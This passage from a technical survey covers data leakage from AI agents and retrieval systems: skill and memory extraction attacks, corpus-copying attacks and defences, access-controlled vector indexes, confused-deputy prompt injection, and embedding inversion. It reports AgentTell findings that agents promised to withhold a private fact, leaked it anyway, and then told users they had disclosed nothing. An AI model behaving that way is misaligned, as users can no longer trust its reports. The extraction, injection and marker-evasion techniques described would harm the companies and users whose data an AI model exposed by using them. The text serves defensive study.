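The evidence that SEEK can defeat a defence is weaker still. Gui and colleagues added a confidentiality policy to a platform called OpenScience, telling the agent to check each reply and refuse if it would reveal a skill's instructions. The three other attacks then extracted none of six skills, and SEEK extracted one, in round 11. But the repeated attack had a higher average score than SEEK, 0.563 against 0.487, even though none of its attempts reached the 0.7 threshold. Both attacks obtained partial disclosures, which can be useful to an adversary even when the score is well below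 the threshold.

Another platform, ClawBio, has two interfaces to the same skills. All six skills leaked through the interface that lets the agent read the skill files, but none leaked through the one that gives it short descriptions of the available tasks and a function that runs the chosen skill. The restricted interface also forbids disclosure, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of keeping the files out of the model's context. The researchers also did not try SEEK against it. They report that normal tasks still worked, though the agent had less flexibility. A refund agent could use a similar design for fixed procedures, with ordinary software applying the $200 limit and returning only "approved" or "needs review".

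Protecting an agent's replies does not keep its files secret if the interface displays them. Gui and colleagues found that two of the closed platforms showed users complete skill files as the agent read them. They left this out of the scores because it is unrelated to how the agent answers.

### The skill execution gap

A stolen procedure doesn't necessarily let a weaker agent do the task. *From Service Access to Capability Theft* (Lyu, Wu et al., 2026) compared commercial and other strong agents with a weaker one that an attacker could run on their own machines. The strong agents passed an average of 76.1% of the tests using their own skills. The weaker agent passed 21.1% without skills and 30.6% with exact copies of the strong agents' skills.

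The paper calls the remaining difference of about 45 points the skill execution gap. If C(A, K) is the pass rate of agent A with skills K, the gap is

C(strong agent, K) − C(weak agent, K)

with the same K in both terms. An instruction such as "clean the data" may be enough for a strong agent, which notices problems and checks its work. A weaker agent needs someone to spell out the checks.

The average gap is probably smaller across tasks in general, because Lyu and colleagues chose 20 kinds of task that the strong agent could complete and the weaker one could not, even with the same skills.

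They then tried to close the gap with an attack called CapaTheft. The attacker needs more than black-box access and must see a trace, a record of the strong agent's tool calls and intermediate results. Many coding agents show traces to users so that they can check the work. The attacker asks the strong agent to do one task and saves a successful trace. A helper model turns the trace into a general workflow, compares it with the weaker agent's failed attempts, and rewrites the skill to cover the missing steps. The weaker agent tries again with the new skill, for up to five rounds.

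One task involved economic tables with the year printed only beside the first quarter. The original skill didn't mention this. The strong agent carried the year down to the other rows, while the weaker one put figures in the wrong years. The rewritten skill added instructions to carry the year down and check that every year had four quarters.

With skills rewritten in this way, two weaker agents passed between 70.8% and 83.7% of new versions of the tasks. In five of eight pairings, they did better than the strong agent they had copied. For each kind of task, the attack used one query to the strong agent on average, took about an hour, and cost $6.32 in helper-model fees.

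Some of the improvement came from the helper model. In a separate test on five kinds of task, the weaker agent passed 7.0% without skills. It passed 43.3% after the helper rewrote its skills using only the weaker agent's failures, and 71.3% when the helper also had the strong agent's trace, so the trace added 28 points. A company can remove part of this advantage by hiding its agent's intermediate steps, but in another five-task test, redacting the trace lowered the pass rate only from 79.1% to 68.2%. The helper could still learn a lot from the finished work and the weaker agent's mistakes.

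For the refund shop, the execution gap matters mainly if the thief is a competitor. A rival that copied the internal procedures might find that its cheaper agent applied them badly. A fraudster only needs to know what the procedures allow, so the gap offers no protection against fraud.

### Stored memories

Some agents keep past requests and their solutions as examples for later work. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) showed in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* that users could extract the stored requests. They tested their attack, MEXTRA, on two agents running on GPT-4o, each with 200 stored requests. With 30 prompts, it recovered 50 requests from an agent that answers questions about medical records and 26 from an online shopping agent.

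The attack prompts had to suit what each agent could do. The shopping agent produced clicks and searches, not written answers, so MEXTRA directed it to type the earlier requests into the shop's search box. Without such directions, the attack recovered only six requests from the shopping agent. A filter that checked only the agent's written replies would miss requests leaked through the search box.

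MEXTRA also recovered more stored requests when the agent's retriever compared spelling than when it compared meaning. It recovered 50 rather than 20 from the medical agent, and 46 rather than 26 from the shopping agent. When the retriever compares spelling, prompts of different lengths can easily reach different requests. When it compares meaning, prompts that all ask for earlier examples tend to reach the same requests because they mean much the same thing. An attacker who knows that the retriever compares meaning can reach more of the memory by adding a product type or another topic to each prompt.

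Zang and colleagues cite two newer attacks from 2026: *ADAM*, which adapts its queries as it goes, and *Isolated but Exposed*. They also tried MEXTRA against their own agents' tools, and it did worse than the adapted version of IKEA.

Neither agent in the MEXTRA tests kept users' memories separate, so any user could obtain requests from all the others. Wang and colleagues note that separating them would limit the attack. This is simple for a customer's preferences, which the agent doesn't need when serving anyone else, but harder for the refund shop's past cases, because the agent uses the case of one customer's dead speaker to decide how to file another's broken headphones. The shop could keep a shared example that includes the product, fault and reason code but omits the customer's name, photograph and order number.

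### Leakage through actions

An agent's choices can reveal what it has read, even if it repeats none of it. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentTell* with agents that browse the web for a user. The user told the agent not to disclose personal details to any website. The agent then learned a private fact on one site, such as the user's trade union, and went to another site to complete a task. There it could choose an option that matched the fact, such as registering for an event through the union, or a general option that worked equally well.

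Agents that had learned the fact chose the matching option in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions and the general option in 31.2%. Agents that had not visited the first site chose the general option 87.2% of the time. The researchers varied the secret and shuffled the options, which rules out a simple preference for one answer or one place on the page.

In formal terms, actions leak a secret if, for some action o and two possible values s and s′ of the secret,

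Pr(O = o | S = s, V = v) ≠ Pr(O = o | S = s′, V = v)

where O is the action, S is the secret and V is everything else the observer knows. The observer doesn't need access to the agent's context. They only need to know that an agent with one secret tends to act differently from an agent with another.

An agent's stated intention to withhold a fact gave little protection. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share the fact, but it revealed the fact in 784 of them (56.7%). One agent noted that it was moving on "without sharing this plan info with the new site" and then opened the guide to the user's exact subscription plan. In about a third of all sessions with a leak, the agent's final message told the user that it had disclosed nothing personal.

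Leakage varied with the kind of secret. Agents often revealed the user's occupation or subscription plan but rarely their bank or health provider. This may be because connecting another account is easier to recognise as a disclosure than choosing a suitable help page.

The secrets in AgentTell came from simple websites that Shahriar and colleagues had built, not from a retrieval corpus, but a company's agent could leak secrets from its corpus in the same way. Suppose the refund shop's corpus contains a private note that one customer may be making false claims. If the agent reads the note and asks for a photograph of a $45 lamp, which is too cheap to need one under the usual rule, a customer who knows the rule can guess why. A bank's agent could similarly reveal a confidential report of suspicious activity by suddenly refusing transfers it would normally make. Checking the agent's words for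 secrets would not catch either leak.

When a task doesn't require a secret, it is safer to keep the secret away from the agent. In the 13 AgentTell scenarios that allowed a comparison, agents whose first task depended on the secret were 70.7 percentage points more likely to choose the matching option than agents that had never seen it. When the first task needed only other details from the same page, the increase was 32.0 points. Agents usually wrote the secret in their notes when the first task depended on it, but usually didn't when the task needed only the other details. Once the secret was in their notes, agents in both groups revealed it more than 80% of the time.

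## How can the corpus be divided so that each user reaches only permitted documents?

Access permissions stopped ToolSiphon because the search tool removed forbidden records before the agent saw them. A company can protect a whole corpus the same way, by having its search tool return only documents the user may read. At the refund shop, customers may read only the 100 chunks of public policy, while the staff who review refunds may read all 10,000 chunks in the corpus.

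Most companies assign reading rights through roles, such as "customer" or "warehouse". Each role comes with a set of documents, and a person with several roles may read everything that any of them allows. With this system, called role-based access control, the company doesn't have to list every permitted reader of every document. It doesn't stop customers from copying the documents they may read.

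### Why the check comes before the model

A company could instead give the model every document and tell it what each user may see, but Mu and colleagues note that permission rules do little to constrain a model's output once the text is in its context.

Letting a language model decide access is also unreliable. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a system in which language models check a user's question, the retrieved documents and the answer against the user's role. The system enforced access with 85% accuracy on invented roles, which the paper describes as not yet good enough for deployment. Ordinary software that compares a document's label with a user's roles makes the same decision every time.

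In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) enforce permissions inside the model instead. They found that a model's internal activity forms distinct clusters when it answers the same question under different permissions, and they steer that activity towards the cluster that matches the user's permissions. This could be a useful second layer of protection, but it only makes a forbidden answer less likely.

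*Permit* (2026) points out that even when documents are filtered, a model can combine permitted pieces of information into something the user was not meant to learn. For example, an employee who may read the total payroll of a five-person team and four of the salaries can find the fifth by subtraction. Because each document passes the filter individually, the company has to notice the problem when it assigns permissions.

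### Four ways to search

Comparing a query with every embedding is slow in a large corpus, so most systems use an approximate index. A common kind, HNSW, links each embedding (or vector) to similar ones. The search follows these links towards the query and keeps a list of the best candidates. A longer list takes more time but improves recall, the share of the k best permitted documents that the search returns.

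The simplest design uses one index for everyone and filters after the search. The tool finds the nearest candidates, discards those the user may not read, and returns the best k that remain. If a role may read a share p of the corpus, and permission has nothing to do with similarity to the query, the tool needs about

n = k / p

candidates. For ten results, a role that may read 40% of the corpus needs about 25 candidates, and a role that may read 1% needs about 1,000. These numbers are only enough on average. With 25 candidates, the first role gets ten or more permitted documents 58% of the time, and it would need 36 candidates to get them 95% of the time. The second role would need about 1,570.

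However, permission and similarity are often related. If a customer asks about approval limits, the nearest chunks are internal procedures, and the tool may have to check hundreds of forbidden chunks before it reaches a public one. A staff member who asks the same question is allowed to read all the nearest chunks, so ten candidates are enough.

A second design also uses one index but filters during the search, so only permitted documents enter the results. This avoids collecting hundreds of candidates just to discard them. However, the links between permitted documents may run through forbidden ones, so a search that ignores forbidden documents completely can get stuck before it reaches the best permitted one. ACORN, a method from 2024, reduces this problem by considering more links from each document, which takes more memory or more work per query.

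In the third design, each role has its own index, which contains only the documents that role may read. A search therefore examines only permitted documents, but every shared document is stored in several indexes. If a corpus has 1,000,000 vectors and three roles may read 600,000, 500,000 and 400,000 of them, the separate indexes store 1.5 million vectors in total. For a user with two roles, the system also has to search both indexes and merge the results.

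The fourth design is a hybrid in which a partition can serve several roles. Suppose that in the same corpus all three roles share 250,000 vectors, and each role also has vectors of its own, numbering 350,000, 250,000 and 150,000. The company could then arrange the vectors in several ways.

| Arrangement | Vectors stored | What each role searches |
|---|---|---|
| One index for everyone | 1,000,000 | The whole corpus, of which it may read 60%, 50% or 40% |
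| One index per role | 1,500,000 | One index, all of it permitted |
| Shared vectors in their own index | 1,000,000 | Two indexes, all of both permitted |
| Shared vectors also copied into the first role's index | 1,250,000 | The first role searches one index and the others two, all permitted |
| Shared vectors merged into the first role's index | 1,000,000 | The first role searches one permitted index; the others also search their own index and this one, of which they may read 42% |

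Giving the shared vectors their own index looks best here because there are only three roles. Ten roles can share documents in up to 1,023 combinations, and searching a separate index for each would be slow, so a hybrid has to copy some groups and merge others.

| Design | Main leakage risk | Recall | Delay | Storage | When permissions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter after search | A missing filter exposes the whole corpus | Falls if the candidate list is too short | Long for roles that may read little | One copy | Update the permission list |
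| Filter during search | A missing filter exposes the whole corpus | Falls if links between permitted documents are poor | Often shorter than filtering afterwards | One copy, sometimes with extra links | Update the permission list |
| One index per role | Searching the wrong index exposes another role's documents | High | Short, but longer for people with several roles | One copy per role that may read the document | Add or delete copies in each affected index |
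| Hybrid | A missing filter exposes the rest of a mixed partition | High if the search allows for forbidden documents | Between the others | Depends on the budget | Update the list and sometimes move documents |

All four designs keep forbidden text from the agent when they work correctly, but they differ in how much a mistake exposes. A tool that filters after the search should not tell the user how many results it removed, because a nonzero count would reveal that the company has restricted documents on the subject.

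Some databases limit how a corpus can be divided. In its documentation for DynamoDB, a database service, AWS warns that the conditions normally used to restrict a user to certain items or fields have no effect on vector search. An administrator can only allow or deny searches of a whole index. A company that relied on its existing rules could therefore let a user search every item in the index. To restrict users to permitted items, it would need separate indexes or its own filter.

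### How much speed the extra storage buys

*Honeybee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2026) chooses partitions to minimise average query time, subject to a memory limit and a minimum recall. It starts with one partition for everyone, then repeatedly takes the largest partition and moves roles out of it where this saves the most time per unit of added memory. All the documents a role may read stay in one partition. If that partition also holds documents the user may not read, a filter removes them from the results.

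With room for 1.25 million vectors in the three-role example, this method could give the first role its own partition of 600,000 and put the other two roles in a partition of 650,000. The share of searched vectors that a role is permitted to read would then rise from 50% to 77% for the second role and from 40% to 62% for the third.

Zhong and colleagues tested Honeybee on a million Wikipedia passages and on standard collections of image vectors. They simulated 1,000 users and 100 roles, with several permission patterns. The main baseline was PostgreSQL's row-level security, which in these tests filtered results after the search. They also compared Honeybee with one index per role, one index per combination of roles, and HQI, an earlier partitioning method that keeps only one copy of each vector.

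The benefit depended heavily on the pattern of permissions. In a hierarchy like a company's departments and offices, where each user could read about 4% of the documents, Honeybee was six times as fast as row-level security and used 1.4 times the memory. One index per role used 3.5 times the memory. When the researchers assigned permissions at random, Honeybee was only 1.3 times as fast and used 1.9 times the memory. When users had up to nine roles and could read more of the corpus, row-level security was about as fast as one index per role, so extra copies added little speed.

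The best-known result, 13.5 times the speed for 1.24 times the memory, comes from searches for 100 documents instead of ten. At that size, searches with row-level security had to scan more than 3,000 candidates to maintain recall. Most agents retrieve far fewer than 100 chunks at a time, so the sixfold improvement is a better guide to what they would gain.

In *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) divide the corpus more finely. Their method, VEDA, groups documents that exactly the same roles may read, then copies or merges these groups to minimise the estimated work needed to answer queries within a storage limit. Unlike Honeybee, VEDA can split one role's documents across several indexes.

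VEDA first searches the indexes in which the user may read every document. If it then has ten results, the distance of the tenth becomes the limit for the rest of the search. It searches each mixed index briefly and continues only if that index might contain something closer. In the tests, it could stop early on at least 68% of its visits to mixed indexes.

The researchers used a million image vectors, about two million vectors from papers, and 212,000 from Amazon book reviews, with 64 to 87 roles. A separate index for each role would have needed 5.3 to 15.1 times the storage. With a limit of 1.1 times the storage, VEDA was on average 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE, a method that chooses indexes based on past queries, and 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as Honeybee. A simpler version, EffVEDA, was nearly as fast and took under four seconds to plan the partitions for the image vectors, while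 VEDA took between 77 seconds and 22 minutes.

The comparison probably overstates VEDA's advantage over Honeybee for a company with more storage to spare. A storage budget of 1.1 leaves less room for copies than Honeybee had in its own best results, and VEDA's advantage in estimated work per query was largest when storage was tight.

Han and colleagues also tested queries that resembled documents outside the user's permissions, like the customer's question about approval limits. VEDA, SIEVE and separate indexes still had a recall of at least 99%. Recall fell to between 90% and 93% with Honeybee and with one index filtered after the search. One version of ACORN stayed between 94% and 97%, while the other was below 40%. A document that an agent misses could contain the exception that decides a case.

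These experiments measured speed, storage and recall, but not leakage, and their techniques matter mainly for large collections. Han and colleagues found that below about 3,000 vectors, comparing the query with every vector was faster than using HNSW. The refund shop could copy its 100 public chunks into a separate partition and compare each customer's query with all of them. The copies would add 1% to its storage, and a customer's search would never touch the other 9,900 chunks.

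### Changes in permissions

A search tool that relies on an old copy of the permissions can return documents a user is no longer allowed to read. Suppose the index updates its permissions every night, and an employee moves from refunds to the warehouse on Monday morning. The employee can still search the refund procedures for the rest of the day, even if the original files are already closed to them.

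In a partitioned corpus, changing a person's role is usually easier than changing a document's permissions. When someone joins a role, Honeybee only has to update the table that lists which partitions to search. When a role loses access to a document, the system may have to delete a copy from one partition and keep it in another. Han and colleagues note that deleting many vectors from one large index can break the links between the remaining vectors and force a rebuild. Partitioning limits this damage to the partitions where the deletions occur.

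The best arrangement also changes over time. Zhong and colleagues added and removed roles without rebuilding the partitions. When they added fewer than five roles, searches stayed about as fast as after a full rebuild, but adding more slowed searches down. Removing roles had little effect on speed.

A company can close access before the index catches up. If the tool is about to return ten results, it needs only ten lookups to check the user's current permissions and remove any the user can no longer access. This check cannot add documents the user has just gained access to, but a missing document is a smaller problem for secrecy than a forbidden one. The system should also end the user's open conversations, because the agent's context may still contain text from before the permissions changed.

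### Whose rights the agent uses

An agent that searches with its own broad access rights instead of the user's can become a confused deputy, like the assistant that let a warehouse worker access the refund procedures. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks to see everyone's salary when only the agent has access to the personnel database.

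The term comes from a much older case, which *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells. A compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory. A user asked it to save some output to the billing file in that directory. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills.

Language models make this mistake easier to provoke because the request can come from a document as well as from the user. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request to make a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment system accepts the order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains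 that models generally aren't trained to question the authority behind an instruction, so one agent may trust another.

One remedy is to give the agent only the rights that everyone in the chain shares. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls this the intersection:

effective rights = rights of user ∩ rights of first agent ∩ rights of second agent

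Suppose the user may read and pay invoices, the first agent may only read them, and the finance agent may do both. The chain as a whole may then only read invoices, because each participant can pass on some or all of its own rights but no others.

The search tool should take the user's identity from the login session. If the model writes the user's role into the search request, someone who falsely claims to be a manager may get a manager's results.

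The intersection works well for reading, but it is too strict for some actions. A customer has no right to call `issue_refund`, so under this rule the refund agent could never pay anyone. The definition in *Proof-of-Continuity*, taken literally, has the same problem, because it covers every case where a program uses a privilege the user lacks at the user's request, including every legitimate refund. Unlike disclosing the internal procedures, issuing refunds is something the shop intends the agent to do for customers.

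The shop could solve this by separating the two jobs. When the agent retrieves text to answer a customer, the tool applies the customer's access rights and searches only the public policy. A separate refund service applies the internal procedures and returns only fixed results, as in the design modelled on ClawBio.

Fixed results work less well in unusual cases, where the agent may need to explain what is missing or ask a follow-up question. Each added kind of result makes the service more useful but reveals a little more about the rules to the customer.

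Agents with more access than they need do not reliably restrain themselves. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested three agents on 12 ordinary office and customer-service tasks. Nobody tried to trick the agents, but none completed every task both correctly and safely. Some finished the job but read information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong person.

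### Summaries, graphs, caches and memories

An agent can use a restricted document to produce new text that carries no restriction. If it summarises an internal procedure and saves the summary in a shared folder, a filter on the original does not protect the summary. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that retrieving, transforming, generating and remembering information each raise new questions about where the information came from and how long to keep it.

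A cautious rule is that only people who may read every source may read the result. If A(d) is the set of people who may read document d, the permitted readers of a summary s of documents d₁ to dₙ are

A(s) = A(d₁) ∩ A(d₂) ∩ … ∩ A(dₙ)

This can be too strict. A monthly report based on files from 20 departments might have no permitted readers, although its totals reveal nothing sensitive. Someone with the right authority would have to check the report and open it to more people. The system also needs a record of which documents went into each summary, or it can't apply the rule or update the summary when permissions change.

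A knowledge graph, which stores people, things and the relations between them, creates another route around the filter. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, studied systems that first search by meaning and then follow links in a graph. A permitted chunk can mention a person or company whose graph entry links to restricted information. At the shop, a public notice about a courier could lead to a private investigation of missing parcels that a text search alone would not have reached.

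The tool therefore has to check permissions again at each link, a defence that *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) credits to Thornton's paper. This check is still needed when a graph replaces the documents. In *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Liu, Zhang and Wang found that graph-based systems may leak less of the original text but are much more vulnerable to attacks that extract entities and their relationships.

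A cache saves answers so that the system can reuse them when someone asks a similar question. Suppose a staff member asks for the refund limit and the system saves "$200". If a customer then asks the same question and the cache matches questions only by wording, the customer gets the staff answer without any search. The cache needs to store the permissions each answer requires and reuse the answer only for people who have them.

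In March 2023, a bug in the software that connected ChatGPT to its cache sometimes returned one user's data to another, according to OpenAI. Some people saw the titles of other users' conversations, and the bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The data came from user accounts, not a retrieval corpus, but the case shows that correct permissions on the original data are not enough if a later component returns it to the wrong person.

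Shared memories need the same labels as documents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists memory shared between agents among the risks that existing security frameworks were not designed for. If the refund agent notes that "claims under $200 pass without review" while helping a member of staff, it should not be able to retrieve that note when it talks to a customer. The shop could also keep each user's memories separate and require approval before anything moves to a shared memory.

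### Recovering text from embeddings

Someone who steals the index avoids all these permissions and can often recover text from the embeddings by inversion.

Vec2text, a method from 2023, does this in two stages. One model guesses the text from its embedding. The software then embeds the guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct it. The second stage repeats several times. In the original paper's strongest result, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

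In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted the method to newer commercial embedding models. They tested 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long, with up to five rounds of correction. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization.

| Embedding model | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
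| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

Many of the other reconstructions were close to the original. The average similarity in meaning was above 87 out of 100 for every kind of ordinary prose, but much lower for computer code. The health-related texts, which were instructions to a chatbot rather than medical records, may have been easier to reconstruct because many followed patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...".

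The sentence "The agent may approve a refund of up to $200 without review." is 60 characters long, so it would just qualify for this test. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered numbers or names correctly, so their figures don't show whether the attack would get the amount right. A typical 800-token chunk is also around 40 times as long as the texts they tested. The results show that an attacker can recover wording from embeddings of short passages, but not how much of a normal company document an attacker would recover.

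The attacker needs the embeddings and access to the same embedding model, which anyone can use if it is a commercial service. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, and the attacker could then use it on any index built with that model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer method, Zero2Text, that skips this training. In Zero2Text, a language model proposes sentences, and the attack keeps those whose embeddings best match the stolen one.

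Changing the embeddings gives limited protection. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) discusses a proposal to multiply every embedding by a secret number. This changes an embedding's length but not its direction, so an attacker can undo it by rescaling the embedding to length 1. Adding random noise makes recovery harder, but it blurs the differences in meaning that the retriever relies on.

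An index needs the same encryption, access controls and deletion rules as the documents it came from, including in its backups. Separate indexes for each role make this harder, because one confidential document may have embeddings in several of them. When the company deletes the document, it has to find and delete all of its embeddings too.

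## What limits leakage to users who are allowed to ask?

Access control limits which documents a user may read, but not how many of them the user can collect. At the refund shop, refund reviewers may search all 10,000 chunks, although reviewing one refund takes only about 20. A reviewer about to join a competitor, or a criminal with a reviewer's password, could request all 10,000, about 500 times what one refund needs, without exceeding any permission.

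To limit leakage, a company can screen queries, restrict what the retriever returns, tell the model what to withhold, check answers before sending them, and count what each user has received. There is less evidence on these defences than on attacks. Mu and colleagues reviewed 152 papers on RAG security and found that the field still concentrates on finding attacks.

### Six attacks against four defences

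The broadest comparison is *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, presented at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2026. Its four collections are medical questions and answers, corporate emails from Enron, Harry Potter text and Pokémon descriptions.

Five of its six attacks are explicit, and the sixth is IKEA, which uses ordinary questions. The explicit attacks differ in how they choose the anchor, the part of the query that steers retrieval. RandText uses random sentences written by a language model, and RandToken uses random tokens. RandEmb builds text whose embedding is close to that of a random sentence from outside the corpus. DGEA searches for text whose embedding is far from the embeddings of all text already stolen. The fifth explicit attack is CopyBreak, the later name for RAG-Thief.

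| Defence | How it works | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Query screening | A language model rejects queries that seem to seek extraction | Stopped most explicit attacks, but not IKEA |
| Similarity cut-off | The retriever drops weak matches | Worked best against RandEmb and DGEA, less well against CopyBreak and IKEA |
| Confidentiality instruction | The system prompt tells the model not to reveal raw or private text | Reduced copying by most attacks, but had less effect on IKEA |
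| Summarising | The model condenses the retrieved text to what the question needs | Reduced copying by every attack |

Query screening works only if a single message reveals the user's intent, and the questions used by IKEA and ToolSiphon don't. General content moderation is even weaker, as SNAPRAG's success against Llama Guard showed.

Detailed, multi-step copying instructions succeeded most often. Telling the model to ignore all previous instructions succeeded least, because it often triggered the model's built-in safeguards. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini copied more than the smaller open models, probably because they follow instructions better.

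IKEA's stealthy approach yields paraphrases instead of the original text. On a collection of Chinese medical conversations, its answers scored 0.23 out of 100 for word overlap with the retrieved text, while DGEA's scored 53. However, the benchmark compares each IKEA answer with all the retrieved passages joined together, while it compares the explicit attacks' answers passage by passage. A short answer scores low against a long block of text even if it contains the one number the attacker wanted.

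### Similarity cut-offs and a misleading score

The benchmark measures retrieval, copying and the two combined. Its retrieval score is

distinct target items retrieved / all items retrieved, counting repeats

where the target is usually the whole corpus. The generation score is the average similarity between the answers and the retrieved items, in either wording or meaning. The combined score counts a distinct item only if the answer also reproduces it closely enough, and again divides by all items retrieved. Finally, the attack success rate is the share of queries that retrieve at least one target item and get an informative answer.

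The table gives the retrieval scores as percentages, averaged over the four collections.

| Attack | No defence | Similarity cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| RandText | 11.7 | 6.0 |
| RandToken | 20.3 | 11.2 |
| RandEmb | 56.9 | 28.7 |
| DGEA | 60.9 | 24.0 |
| CopyBreak | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| IKEA | 24.5 | 31.3 |

IKEA appears to do better with the defence in place, but this doesn't show that it took more documents. Suppose its queries return 1,000 items without a cut-off, of which 245 are distinct. Its score, the share of returned items that are distinct, is 24.5%. If the cut-off removes 400 items and leaves 188 distinct ones, the score rises to 188/600, or 31.3%, although the attacker has 57 fewer documents. The cut-off may have removed more repeats than new items. For the attacks whose scores fell, the table probably understates the defence's benefit, because the cut-off reduced the total number of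 items as well as the share that were new.

DGEA's high score without a defence depends on the attacker using the same embedding model as the target. With a different model, it does much worse. CopyBreak and IKEA use natural sentences, which work about equally well with any of the three embedding models in the benchmark.

The effect of a cut-off depends on where the company sets it. On the medical collection, queries from RandEmb and DGEA typically matched documents with a similarity of about 0.2, while those from CopyBreak and IKEA matched with about 0.4. A cut-off of 0.3 therefore mainly hurt attacks with unnatural queries, such as RandEmb and DGEA. Raising it to 0.5 or 0.7 brought nearly every attack's retrieval score close to zero, but recall for legitimate questions also fell sharply.

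A customer's message, such as "my thing came smashed", may match the policy on damaged goods only weakly, while a dishonest reviewer who knows the shop's vocabulary can write one that matches it very well. The shop should therefore choose its similarity cut-off by testing real customers' questions. A modest cut-off will still block random probing, but it can't distinguish employees from thieves who write like them.

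### Summaries and overlap checks

Summarising limits copying, but how much it helps varies widely. It cut RandToken's word-overlap score from 100 to 4 in the benchmark's Vietnamese medical collection, but only from 61 to 36 in the Chinese one.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, measured how much of a corpus attackers could recover despite several defences. They ran RAG-Thief and the attack from *Pirates of the RAG* on three assistants, each with a corpus of 500 chunks, allowing up to 1,500 attempts. The attackers knew each assistant's subject. A chunk counted as recovered only if the attacker's copy was close to it in both wording and meaning.

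| Defence | Recovery compared with no defence | Computation compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking the retrieved chunks | 98% | 1.06 times |
| Summarising | 67% | 4.80 times |
| RAGFort | 60% | 3.25 times |
| CanaryRAG | 4% | 1.90 times |

RAGFort changes the index to separate topics more clearly and restricts the details that the model can write. CanaryRAG is the researchers' own method.

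A company could also rewrite the corpus in advance so that the retriever never has access to the original wording. In the KDD benchmark, a rewriting method called SAGE reduced copying more than summarising did. Its estimated cost was under $2 for 1,300 Pokémon entries and about $6,100 for 517,000 Enron emails, which would take more than ten days to process. Rewriting the refund shop's 10,000 chunks would be affordable, but the rewritten procedures would still have to include every amount and exception that a fraudster wants to know.

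Another approach is to compare each answer with the retrieved chunks and block it if they overlap too much. Xie and colleagues explain why this often fails. An attacker can tell the model to reverse the letters or encode the text, which defeats a comparison of wording. Comparing meaning instead would block many good answers, because a good answer often means the same as its source. If a customer asks how long they have to return a faulty kettle, the best answer repeats the shop's policy almost word for word.

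CanaryRAG adds random marker strings, which a legitimate answer never contains, to the retrieved chunks before the model reads them. Software checks each part of the answer for markers before releasing it, and stops the answer if the model has copied a chunk with its markers.

An attacker who knows about the markers can tell the model to leave them out. CanaryRAG therefore privately runs each message a second time with an added instruction to print the markers. Ordinary questions don't interfere with that instruction, but messages that tell the model to hide or encode strange text usually do, so missing markers in the second run indicate an attack. The second run raised detection from 51.8% to 94.1% for attacks that suppressed the markers, and from 23.4% to 95.6% for attacks that disguised the output. False alarms affected at most 0.15% of benign queries.

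These are good results against bulk copying, but Xie and colleagues exclude questions that target a single fact, arguing that they are a very inefficient way to rebuild a corpus. That is true, but a fraudster doesn't need to rebuild it. If someone uses a reviewer's account to ask for the approval limit and the model answers "$200", the answer contains no marker that would cause the software to stop it.

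### What differential privacy promises

The defences so far reduce leakage by known attacks. Differential privacy instead gives a mathematical limit that covers any attack on the system's answers. A system M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two corpora D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much one record can change the probability of an answer, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no answer can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with a record as without it. A membership inference attack with a 1% false-positive rate could detect at most 1.1% of the documents that are present. At ε = 1, it could detect up to 2.7%. At ε = 10, an answer can be up to about 22,000 times as likely with the record, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

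Most systems limit this leakage by combining many documents and adding randomness. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DP-KSA, a method that releases only keywords. Suppose a reviewer asks what evidence customers usually send for broken kettles. The system retrieves 50 past cases, and the model writes a separate answer from each. Software then counts how many answers contain each word and looks for a large gap in the counts.

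If "photograph" appears in 40 answers and the next most common word in only 12, the gap is 28. Changing one case changes one answer, which can shift each count by at most one and the gap by at most two. The software adds random noise to the gap. If the result is more than two, the software releases the words above the gap, and the model writes the final answer from only those words and the question. Otherwise, the model answers without any retrieved information.

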